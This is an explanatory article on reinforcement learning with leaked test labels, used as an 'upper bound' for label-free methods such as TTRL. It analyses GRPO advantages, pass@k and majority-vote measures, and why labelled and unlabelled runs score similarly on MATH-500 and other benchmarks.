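# Reinforcement learning on labelled test questions: its use as an upper bound and its effect on benchmark results

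## What test labels are and how reinforcement learning uses them

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of questions with known correct answers, called labels. A program compares the model's answer to each question with the label, and the share of matches is the model's score. Researchers normally keep test questions out of the training data. In a few papers, however, they openly train a model on the test questions by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outputs). They compute the reward from the labels and report the resulting score as an upper bound for methods that have no access to the labels. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls such a run "RL (leakage)"; it is also called leaked-label RL.

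Two other cases can look much the same in a table of results. A researcher may train on the test questions without using their labels, which is a different and often legitimate experiment. A model's training data may also include test questions without anyone having declared it, or even knowing, which is usually called contamination.

### What a test score estimates

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes the aim of supervised learning as finding a predictor with low expected error over a whole population of examples. Researchers don't have the whole population, so they minimise the average error on a sample. The two errors can differ greatly. For example, a lookup table of the training answers makes no errors on the sample but is useless on other examples. A test set is a second sample that was not used in training, so the error on it can estimate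 the error on the population. A score of 90% on 500 competition problems suggests a score of about 90% on similar problems. Once the model has trained on those 500 problems, its score describes only its performance on them.

Keeping test problems out of the training data is hard when that data is a large part of the public internet. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, on 164 problems they had written by hand. They wrote their own because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the competition site Codeforces.

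Most of the work on leaked labels uses four older benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science:

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Number of questions | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | A subset of MATH, a collection of competition problems | 500 | A number or short expression |
| AMC | American Mathematics Competitions | 83 | A number |
| AIME | American Invitational Mathematics Examination | 30 per year | A whole number from 0 to 999 |
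| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 198 | One of four options |

A benchmark's format affects how its scores should be read. Blind guessing earns about 25% on GPQA-Diamond and almost nothing on AIME, where a single question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Large models have had little left to gain on MATH-500 for some time. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), scored 97.3% on MATH-500, 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 71.5% on GPQA-Diamond. The small open models in the leaked-label experiments start much lower.

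### From label to reward

These benchmarks suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts this setting, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, with the older one in which humans or a learned reward model judge each response. The model writes several responses to each question. A program extracts the final answer from each response, typically from a box that the prompt asks for, compares it with the label, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then updates the model's parameters to make the better responses more probable and the worse ones less probable, and repeats the process with other questions. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, this way for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question. They also rewarded correct formatting,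 but put no constraint on the reasoning that led to the answer.

Reinforcement learning uses the label only to compare it with the model's answer, and never adds it to the text that the model trains on. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by contrast, trains a model to reproduce a given text token by token, so if the text contains the answer, the model is trained directly to produce that answer.

What remains is to turn ones and zeros into an update. The algorithm in most of these experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which grades each response against the others in its group. The grade is called the advantage:

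A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over all responses to the same question. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a MATH-500 question that asks for how many whole numbers n greater than 1 the number 2^24 is a perfect nth power. The label is 7, because 24 has seven divisors apart from 1. Suppose a model answers eight times and gives 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 6, 12 and 23. (The 8s come from wrongly counting n = 1.) Two rewards are 1 and six are 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. The exact values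 depend on how the software computes the standard deviation, a point *OR Else* (2026) raises about GRPO generally. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the variance would give +1.62 and −0.54.

The advantage of a correct response depends on how many responses in the group are correct. One correct response in eight gets +2.65, and four in eight get +1 each. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of training with groups of eight, notes that a question with no successes, or with eight, contributes no update at that step. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, make the same point about base models, those fresh from pre-training. If a model cannot sample even one response that ends in the right answer, there is no reward signal to learn from. Leaked-label RL can therefore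 make an occasional right answer frequent, but it has no direct way to supply an answer that the model never produces. Progress on other questions may enable the model to produce that answer later in the run.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that nearly all responses get right or nearly all get wrong. Liu and colleagues treat this as a bias and drop the division in their variant, Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends the same fix, using a group split seven to one as its example. The effect is moderate. In the runs that *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* covers, the scaling factor was about 17% larger for the hardest questions than for easy ones, counting only steps with a mixed outcome. Still, a leaked-label score depends on the algorithm, and another variant or a longer run might well produce a different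 "ceiling".

The reward formula does not require a true label. *CPMobius* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the response's answer equals a reference answer, which can be either the ground truth or the answer that most of the model's own responses share. The second kind of reference is called a pseudo-label. In the example, the pseudo-label would be 8, so the three responses that wrongly answered 8 would get a reward of 1 and the two correct ones would get 0. The rest of the training loop can stay the same, so a labelled run is a convenient comparison for a label-free one.

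### Three measures of accuracy

The same eight responses give very different scores, depending on the measure. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single response: two out of eight, or 25%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses is right. Chen and colleagues estimate it from n responses, of which c are correct, as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 4 that is 1 − 15/70, about 79%. It is tempting to put the 25% into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead, which gives 68%, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. At k = 8 the score is 100%, since a right answer is certainly in there somewhere.

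Maj@n is the accuracy of the most common answer among n responses. Here it is zero, because 8 has three votes and 7 has two. The method comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). "Majority" is a loose word for it, because the winner needs only more votes than any other answer. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) states this rule explicitly and breaks ties at random. Benchmark scores are averages of these figures over all questions.

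Voting chooses an answer without labels and uses them only to mark it, whereas pass@k uses labels to find a correct answer among the k samples. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the tests in advance and picks the best of k. Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each and 70.2% when one correct attempt out of 100 was enough. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) describes the gap between pass@k and the vote as headroom, meaning that the right answer is among the samples but voting doesn't select it. This interpretation needs care on multiple-choice questions, because eight blind guesses at a four-option question include the right letter 90% of the time. A high pass@8 on GPQA-Diamond is therefore weak evidence that a model can work out the answers.

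### Question, answer and worked solution

"Trained on the test set" can refer to at least three levels of exposure. Training may have used only the questions, the questions with their final answers, or the questions with full worked solutions. The stage of training determines which of these are possible.

All three can happen in pre-training, the first and longest stage, where a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Wu and colleagues point to GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems alongside their official solutions. A crawler that collects such a page collects both the problems and the solutions, even if no one intended it to.

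SFT needs a text to imitate, so exposure at this stage usually means that the model sees an answer or a worked solution. The question alone is enough only if the text to imitate comes from elsewhere. For example, Zuo and colleagues mention older self-training methods in which a model trains on its own solutions that agree with the majority vote.

Reinforcement learning needs only the question when the reward is based on a pseudo-label. Leaked-label RL also uses the question's final answer. If the reward depends only on the model's final answer, training does not use a worked solution.

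Leaked-label RL is therefore an intermediate degree of exposure to the test. A model that had memorised 500 worked solutions could score close to 100% on MATH-500, while reinforcement learning on the 500 final answers may not reach that score. The "upper bound" therefore does not limit how much leakage in general can raise a score. Exposure can also accumulate across training stages. If the pre-training data included a problem and its solution, a researcher who later openly trains the model on the label is declaring only part of the total exposure.

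### What an upper-bound row is for

Researchers were comparing methods with a better-informed run long before they applied reinforcement learning to language models. The practice was common in domain adaptation, where the task is to adapt a classifier from a labelled "source" collection of images to a "target" collection whose labels the method may not use. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) compares its method with a classifier trained only on the source images and with one trained on the target images and their labels. When the task was to move from plain handwritten digits to digits on photographic backgrounds, the source-only classifier scored 57.5%, the new method 81.5%, and the classifier trained on target labels 98.9%. The new method closed 57.9% of the gap between the other two.

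The two rows give a scale for judging the 81.5% score, but that scale can mislead. On another pair of collections, synthetic numbers and photographed house numbers, the same method covered 66% of the gap while improving accuracy by less than four points, because the gap was small. According to the 2014 paper, its upper bound requires abundant target data and a considerable difference between the two collections.

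Leaked-label RL goes further than these precedents because it trains on the same labelled items that make up its score. In *Domain Adaptation for Image Classification of Defects in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025), for example, the row marked "Oracle (upper bound)" comes from a classifier trained on labelled images from the same domain as the test data, rather than on the test images themselves.

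Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered a milder case, in which researchers use accuracy on the test domain only to choose a method's settings. They do not accept even this as valid benchmarking. They ask researchers to declare such oracle results, to limit access to the test domain (they allowed themselves 20 queries per algorithm), and to avoid comparing the results with baselines that had no such access. They warn that without limits the results may become meaningless, because researchers could train on the test data. Leaked-label RL does essentially this. Its score can be a useful reference point, as long as researchers do not rank it against methods that had no access to the test labels.

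### Adapting to test inputs without labels

Training on test inputs without their labels has a better reputation. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, do this with an image classifier. They first train it on two tasks, naming the object in a picture and telling by what multiple of 90 degrees the picture has been rotated. The second task needs no human labels, because the program that rotates the picture sets the angle. For each test image, they train the classifier for ten steps on the rotation task with that image, have it name the object, and then discard the changes to its parameters. An online version keeps the changes and takes one step per image. On a set of video frames, accuracy was 41.4% for the plain classifier, 45.2% for the ten-step version and 45.4% for the online version.

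The model in such a procedure only has to do well on the current input. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022), which replaces rotation with the reconstruction of a picture that is three-quarters hidden, describes this as overfitting to a single sample that happens to be the test sample. The procedure can be applied to any new input, so its test score still estimates performance in use. This is no longer true if the procedure uses test labels, because new inputs do not come with labels. OPIG's *Maybe we should train on our test set?* (2024), a post on an Oxford research group's blog, makes the same distinction, saying that adapting with test labels would be "just cheating".

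Sun and colleagues also compared their online version with a domain-adaptation method that had the entire unlabelled test set from the start. Because that method always had more information, they considered it an oracle rather than a baseline. The online version scored higher on 13 of 15 types of image corruption. They attributed this to the oracle having to find features that worked for both the training and test images, while the online version could forget the training images. Extra information therefore doesn't guarantee a higher score, and an "upper bound" needs to be checked by experiment. Zuo and colleagues applied both ideas to language models. They adapted a model to a whole benchmark of unlabelled questions, using a majority vote in place of the rotation task, and ran a labelled version for comparison.

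## Test-time reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and its labelled comparison run

In April 2025, Zuo and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab released TTRL, a method for further training a model on unlabelled questions. They describe the implementation on their code page as a simple change to the reward function.

### How TTRL trains on a benchmark

For each question, the model writes 64 responses. A program extracts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label. The program then keeps 32 of the responses for training and rewards those that match the pseudo-label. Voting among 64 responses gives a steadier result than voting among 32, and training on 32 saves computation. The program takes a new vote each time a question is repeated, so the pseudo-label can change as the model changes.

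Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each benchmark. They used 10 episodes (passes through the questions) for MATH-500, 30 for AMC and 80 for AIME 2024, because small, hard sets need more passes. This gave 320 rewarded responses per MATH-500 question and 2,560 per AIME question. They also removed the penalty often used to keep a model close to its starting point.

Anyone who chooses the number of episodes, the sampling temperature or the stopping point by looking at test accuracy is still using the labels. Zuo and colleagues suggest monitoring three things that need no labels: how uncertain the model is about its next token (its entropy), the average reward from the vote, and the share of responses that give the most common answer. In their failed runs on AIME 2024, which used a poor choice of temperature or batch size, entropy stayed high throughout.

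### Results on four benchmarks

The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. The table shows pass@1 (in per cent) before and after TTRL for this model, a smaller model from the same family and a model from Meta.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 |
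| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 |

These are large gains for training without labels, but they are not universal. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small rise on GPQA for the same model under TTRL, from 23.0% to 25.5%, but both scores are about what random guessing would get. It also reports a clear failure on Minerva, another mathematics benchmark. The model started at 10.1%, peaked at 10.8% or 14.5% depending on the number of samples, and then got significantly worse as training continued. The paper's own variant of TTRL, which gives no positive reward when the vote is weak, scored above 41% on the same questions, so the model could have improved much more.

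The original experiment also has a second set of published results. The first version of the paper measured pass@1 by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and reported increases from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2024 and from 50.6% to 84.2% on MATH-500. The revised version samples its responses. The relative gain on AIME rose from 159% in the first version to 211% in the abstract by Zuo and colleagues for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, mainly because the starting score was lower. The gain in percentage points hardly changed (26.6 against 27.3). Chance also visibly affects greedy-decoding scores on a 30-question test. Zuo and colleagues ran the AIME experiment three more times and got 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7%, a difference of one question.

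### Two candidate ceilings

Zuo and colleagues consider two upper limits on how well test-time reinforcement learning could perform: the starting model's maj@n and reinforcement learning with the true labels.

After TTRL, the average accuracy of a single response from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was higher than the starting model's maj@64 on every benchmark plotted, and a majority vote among the trained model's responses scored higher still. The starting model's maj@n would seem to be a natural limit on single-response accuracy, because the reward only pushes the model to agree with its own majority.

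*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same contributors, helps explain how this can happen. It proves that if the majority answer to a question never changes during training, the probability of that answer converges to 1. If that held for every question, final accuracy would equal the starting maj@n. The gain above that level must therefore come from questions whose majority answer changed from wrong to right during training. The reward on such a question favours the wrong answer at first, so the change probably comes mostly from training on other questions.

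A smaller experiment by He and colleagues gives some direct evidence of this kind of spillover. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on six MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with a reward based on the model's own confidence instead of a vote. On all six, the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other problems, which it had not trained on, nevertheless went from wrong to right. Maj@n is therefore a useful reference point but not a real ceiling.

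The labelled run, "RL (leakage)", better fits the term "upper bound". TTRL trains on estimated labels, so Zuo and colleagues consider the same training with the real labels its natural upper bound. They add that training directly on the test data is the most efficient way to raise a score on a particular dataset, although researchers rarely study it because of the leak. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B both ways on MATH-500, and TTRL's accuracy curve over the course of training came close to the labelled run's. They concluded that reinforcement learning without labels can improve a model by an amount comparable to supervised learning, even when the supervised run has the leaked answers.

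This comparison appears in one figure and covers one model on one benchmark. The paper reports no labelled runs on AIME 2024, AMC or GPQA-Diamond, or for the other models. In the first version, Zuo and colleagues nevertheless wrote that TTRL can reach the empirical upper bound on challenging tasks with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. They based this on the rise of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 33.0% to 80.0% (73.0% in the revised version) on MATH-500, but had no labelled run of that model to compare it with.

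### The path from a label to the weights

Tracing how the training loop uses a label and what that label can change helps in judging what two close curves mean.

The label affects training only through the reward, which marks each response right or wrong, however long its reasoning, without identifying the step that went wrong. GRPO converts this reward into an advantage and applies it to every token in the response. Yan and colleagues write the advantage of a rewarded response as √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share of the group that earned a reward. If only one response in a group of 32 is correct, its advantage is √31, or about 5.6. A group with no correct responses produces no update.

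Repeated passes make this limit less severe. Suppose the model gives the true answer to a question 2% of the time. A group of 32 responses contains at least one correct response with probability 1 − 0.98^32, or about 48%. Roughly half the early passes therefore provide no training signal for this question, while the others give one or two responses a large advantage. Suppose also that each successful pass doubles the odds of the true answer. (For a fixed 0-or-1 reward, the formula that He and colleagues give for the ideal update does multiply the odds by a constant, but the factor of two is only illustrative.) After six successful passes, the odds rise from 1:49 to 64:49, and the model gives the true answer 57% of the time. After ten, it does so 95% of the time. Groups without a correct response become rare as the probability rises, so six doublings take about eight passes on average and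 ten take about twelve.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single labelled problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. The problem comes down to the cube root of 2048, which is about 12.7, but the label in the dataset was 12.8. Before training, 57.8% of 128 sampled responses gave 12.7 and only 6.3% gave 12.8. With 1,024 responses per step, accuracy against the label still approached 100% before step 100. Rewarding the label therefore moved the model away from its majority answer, even though that answer was arguably right. Problems on which the model could hardly ever earn a reward were much less useful as the single training example.

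TTRL would have trained the model to answer 12.7. The two kinds of run give different rewards only on questions where the vote is wrong, and even then the difference may not change the score. If the model never samples the true answer, the labelled run has nothing to reinforce and TTRL reinforces a wrong answer, so the question scores zero either way. Ignoring any effect of training on other questions, the labelled run can score higher than TTRL only on questions where the model sometimes gives the true answer but a wrong one outvotes it. On a benchmark with few such questions, the two curves will be close together.

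MATH-500 may well be such a benchmark for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the model's average accuracy is 83.4%, it must answer at least two-thirds of the questions correctly more than half the time. On those questions the vote matches the label, so both give the same rewards. The true share is probably much larger than two-thirds.

### Wrong votes and the "lucky hit"

This does not explain the gain on AIME 2024, where the vote was wrong on most questions. Zuo and colleagues noticed that a wrong pseudo-label can still produce many correct rewards, an effect they call a "lucky hit" on their conference poster.

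Suppose the vote is wrong. A response that gives the majority answer gets a 1 and should have got a 0. A response that gives the true answer gets a 0 and should have got a 1. Every other response is wrong, differs from the pseudo-label and gets the 0 that it deserves. Hence, for a question with a wrong vote,

share of correct rewards = 1 − (share of true answer) − (share of majority answer)

One example is an AIME question whose true answer is 336. Of 32 responses, five give 48, one gives 336, and the other 26 give a scatter of different numbers. The pseudo-label is 48, which is wrong, but 26 of the 32 rewards (81%) are the same as the true label would have given. This share depends on how scattered the answers are. In the earlier example about perfect powers, where three of eight responses gave the majority answer and two gave the true one, only 3/8 of the rewards are correct.

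For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, Zuo and colleagues report a label accuracy (the share of questions with a right vote) of 37% and a reward accuracy (the share of responses with a right reward) of 92%. At the start of training, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses. When the vote is wrong, only responses that give the majority answer or the true answer get the wrong reward, so the two accuracies are consistent if these made up about 13% of responses on those questions. A weak model may therefore receive more accurate rewards than a better one, because its mistakes are more varied.

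The 92% is less impressive than it sounds because nearly all of the starting model's responses to AIME questions are wrong, so most of the correct rewards are zeros. For a model that scores 12.9%, a reward function that gave every response 0 would be right about 87% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from it.

Responses with larger advantages have more effect on training. In the example, the five responses that say 48 get +2.32 each and the other 27 get −0.43 each. The positive and negative advantages always sum to zero, so half of the total weight goes to reinforcing a wrong answer. Only 48% of the signal is in the right direction when responses are weighted by the size of their advantage, compared with 81% when they are counted equally.

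Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar objection to using GRPO with votes. A rare rewarded response is valuable and deserves a large advantage when the labels are true, but with votes, few rewarded responses mean little agreement, which is when the pseudo-label is least reliable. When they removed the normalisation and retrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its score after TTRL rose from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500. The AIME gain amounts to only about one and a half questions, but scores rose on both benchmarks.

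On questions where the majority vote is wrong, reward accuracy also tends to fall towards zero during training, as the majority answer takes a larger share of the responses. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems during training in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. On the MATH-500 problems where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse or stayed wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training and almost never by the final third.

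The lucky hit probably accounts for only part of the AIME result. Accuracy ended at 40.2%, not far above the label accuracy of 37%. A model that only learned to give its own majority answer every time would have made most of the improvement. Meanwhile, the accurate zeros may have helped by doing little harm on the questions with wrong labels.

### Other explanations for the close curves

The two curves on MATH-500 are close, and Zuo and colleagues infer from this that voting is nearly as good as supervision. Several other things can make two curves close, and most of them apply here.

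One problem is that MATH-500 may be saturated. The first version of the paper lists other models built on the same base. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which used 3.1 million labelled examples, scored 83.6% on MATH-500, and PRIME-Zero-7B, which used 230,000, scored 83.8%. TTRL scored 84.2%. If models trained with such different amounts of supervision score within a point of each other, the benchmark can barely distinguish between them. Small differences are also hard to interpret. In the TTRL results that Yan and colleagues list for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the score was 83.4% with 64 samples per question and 85.7% with 32, and fewer votes are unlikely to have improved the method. AIME 2024 would have been a harder test, since the vote was wrong on about 63% of its questions and the true labels would have corrected far more answers.

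Format is another explanation, and the evidence for it is strong. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each separately. The gain shrank from 45.4 points at level 1 to 16.8 at level 5, and they took this as a sign that the model lacks the prior knowledge to learn from harder questions. But before training, the model scored lower on level 1 (25.9%) than on level 3 (36.3%), and its level-1 responses were the longest, averaging 2,339 tokens under a limit of 3,072. Difficulty explains neither result, but a model that runs on past the answer, or never states it in the form the program requires, would produce this pattern. After TTRL, the level-1 responses averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%.

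Another run from the study with the wind problem supports this reading. Training on a different problem from the same collection, again as the only labelled example, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. TTRL raised the same model to 73.0% by training on all 500 test questions. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of such gains to the model learning the answer format, whether it trains on one example or more than a thousand, although they find that some examples, including the wind problem, produce gains beyond format. If most of the improvement requires no information about the test questions, labelled and unlabelled runs will both achieve most of it. Only the last few percentage points on the graph would then be informative, and one figure is not enough to draw a conclusion from them.

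The model may also have been able to recall many of the answers, since Qwen2.5 had probably memorised much of MATH-500 in pre-training, as Wu and colleagues argue. When a model can recall an answer, its majority vote will tend to be correct, and then the label adds nothing.

Finally, how closely the voting and labelled runs match may depend on when training stops. He et al. trained a small Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with votes and once with true labels. On three separate benchmarks, the voting run was at first about as accurate as the labelled run, and sometimes more accurate. Later its accuracy collapsed while the reward from the vote kept rising. With 128 problems or fewer, training stayed stable for all 600 steps, but with 512, about the size of MATH-500, it collapsed in each of three repeats. The model and problems were different from those of Zuo et al., so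 these results raise the possibility, but don't show, that Zuo et al.'s two curves would have diverged in a longer run.

The gains are still real, but Lin and colleagues found that models learned to solve few new problems. Over three models and two benchmarks, they classed 44.5% of problems as solvable from the start and only 0.7% as newly learned, while accuracy fell on 21.6%. Their standard is strict, since a problem counts as learned only if the model goes from no ability to solve it to full ability. A run trained on the true labels might not do much better by that standard, because it too needs a correct response to reinforce. True labels ought to help with the problems where accuracy fell, whose share varied a great deal between models. On MATH-500 it was 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The average score can hide such losses entirely.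 The Llama model's score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% even though its accuracy fell on more than half of the problems. A labelled run with the Llama model would therefore have been a much more demanding comparison than the one with Qwen.

### The transfer tests

To address the suspicion of overfitting, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with TTRL on one benchmark at a time and tested it on the others. Accuracy rose substantially in every case. They concluded that the gains are general, and put it more bluntly on the poster under the heading "Not Overfitting to Test Data".

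The tests are good evidence that TTRL does more than learn answers to particular questions. They are much weaker evidence against the explanation that the gains come from learning the output format, which also predicts that gains on one mathematics benchmark will carry over to another. A model that has learned to stop and state its answer on AMC problems will do the same on MATH-500.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, ran a stricter version of the test and drew a different conclusion. They split MATH-500 randomly into two halves and trained a range of models on one half, first with a single labelled example and then by majority vote. Accuracy on the unseen half was almost the same as on the training half. They take this as support for using such training to make models familiar with a task before comparing them. They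 argue that a base model's low score often has more to do with an unfamiliar task than with reasoning ability. In published results, fine-tuned variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had beaten the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model received the same label-free training, the gap almost disappeared, although models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead.

Splitting MATH-500 this way would also show how much the leaked labels affected the comparison. A researcher could train with true labels on one half of the benchmark and measure accuracy on both halves. The difference in accuracy would estimate how much of the labelled score comes from training on those particular questions and answers, and how much would carry over to new questions.

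## Label-free methods that match, beat or fall short of the labelled run

Zuo and colleagues called their labelled run on MATH-500 an upper bound, and TTRL, their label-free method, came close to it. In several papers from 2026, a label-free method scores higher than the labelled run that was meant to be its upper bound. Whether this is surprising depends on what "upper bound" means.

### A bound and a reference run

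Let J(θ) be the average benchmark accuracy of a model with parameters θ. No training method can raise the model's accuracy above the maximum of J over all possible θ. But a model with seven billion parameters has room to store 500 short answers, so that maximum is probably close to 100%, which makes it useless as a mathematical bound.

The best training procedure with access to the labels is at least as good as the best one without it, because a researcher who has the labels can always ignore them. But a leaked-label run is only one such procedure, and a label-free run could end at parameters that score higher. The model can reach at least the labelled run's accuracy, so that score is, strictly speaking, a lower bound on the maximum.

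A better name for such a run is an empirical reference run. It measures the value of the labels only if it differs from the label-free run in nothing except the reward, and few published comparisons meet that condition. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-TTRL*, apply test-time reinforcement learning to image generation. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, and Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TTPO*, modify TTRL for reasoning problems. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, repeat the original comparison on MATH-500 with more models and more runs. Their reference runs have little in common:

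| Source | Training questions of the reference run | Reward or target | Budget | Result of the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Test prompts | Score from a reward model | Same number of steps as the label-free run | Behind on TIIF-Bench and DPG-Bench |
| Zhao and colleagues | Not specified | True labels | Steps not specified | Ahead on three benchmarks, behind on MATH-500 |
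| Wang, Lu and colleagues, separate set | OpenThoughts, a labelled collection of problems | True labels | 500 steps for GRPO, 100 for distillation | Slightly behind |
| Wang, Lu and colleagues, test set | AIME 2026 | A teacher that sees the true answer | 100 steps | Behind |
| Vakada and colleagues | MATH-500 | True labels | 200 steps, three runs each | Ahead or behind, depending on how many parameters they train |

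### How a better-informed run can lose

The "RL leakage" run in *Meta-TTRL* does not use labels, because many different pictures can satisfy the same prompt and there is no single correct answer to leak. Both runs train on the test prompts but score the pictures differently. The leakage run uses UnifiedReward, a separate model trained to judge images. Meta-TTRL uses a frozen copy of the model under training, which turns the prompt into yes/no questions (such as whether the toaster is square) and estimates how likely it is that each picture meets the requirements. For all three models that Tan and colleagues tested, Meta-TTRL scored higher than the leakage run on TIIF-Bench and DPG-Bench, which measure how well a picture follows its prompt. Both runs train on proxies for the benchmark score, and an imperfect reward model limits how far training can raise that score, because training favours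 pictures the reward model scores highly even when the benchmark scores them lower.

Tan and colleagues believe that Meta-TTRL did better because a model learns best from feedback that matches its own abilities. One of their experiments supports this, since a far larger outside model, which wrote and scored its own questions, gave worse results in six of eight categories on another benchmark, T2I-CompBench++. But most of the benefit may come from breaking the prompt into questions that are easy to check. In a second experiment, they kept the model's own questions but had GIT, an older question-answering model, check the pictures. Janus-Pro-7B, the weakest of the three image generators, still gained 11.9 points on T2I-CompBench++, compared with 13.7 when it did its own checking.

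*ECHO* compares its label-free method with ordinary GRPO trained on true labels, so the two runs differ in algorithm as well as labels. ECHO samples answers as a branching tree, cuts off branches where the model's confidence stays low, and gives more weight to tokens the model was uncertain about. With Qwen3-8B, ECHO scored 1.9 points lower than GRPO on AIME 2024, 0.8 lower on both AMC and GPQA-Diamond, and 2.0 higher on MATH-500. The AIME difference is less than one question, and the higher MATH-500 score may be due to the tree search.

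The rows in this comparison also probably do not all use the same measure. ECHO's four scores are identical to the pass@16 scores that Zhao and colleagues report elsewhere, after training on AIME 2024 without labels. The untrained model scores 39.4% on AIME 2024 in this comparison, but 50.0% in their pass@16 results. The labelled run's 55.2% does not correspond to a whole number of questions out of 30, as a single pass@16 count would. If it is the average accuracy of one response, the labelled run was actually well ahead of ECHO.

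TTPO shows that using true labels can lead to a lower score. It builds on self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the question and an answer, the student sees only the question, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. TTPO does this for responses that agree with the majority vote and penalises those that disagree. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B this way on AIME 2026, then replaced the votes with the true answers, changing nothing else. The version with votes scored higher than the version with true answers. It also scored higher than "OPSD (Leakage)", their name for plain self-distillation with the true answers.

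Their explanation is that the true labels left the method with little to learn from. The vote is one of the responses, so at least one response always matches it. On a hard question, often no response matches the true label, which leaves the distillation part with no responses to work on and the penalty part with no differences in reward. This happened often because the student answered without Qwen3's extended "thinking" mode. The untrained model scores 8.8% on AIME 2026 without that mode and 37.8% with it.

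The votes helped even though they were wrong on about 85% of the questions. When the vote was wrong, about 79% of the responses that disagreed with it were also wrong, so penalising them was still correct, much as in TTRL's "lucky hit". The teacher also used thinking mode, and the student could learn from its more careful reasoning whatever the answer was. In a related experiment on OpenThoughts, a teacher that saw no answer raised the score on AIME 2026 from 37.8% to 45.8%, and one that saw the voted answer raised it to 46.5%. Because seeing the voted answer added only 0.7 points, correcting it is unlikely to add much.

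TTPO's lead over labelled self-distillation on OpenThoughts is small as well. Averaged over five competitions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.1% with TTPO, 39.7% with labelled self-distillation and 35.7% with labelled GRPO. Wang, Lu and colleagues took the best checkpoint of each run, so the test scores helped to choose the model, and chance can easily account for the 0.4-point lead. TTPO also used more computation per question, since it voted over 64 responses and labelled self-distillation used one.

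### A controlled comparison on MATH-500

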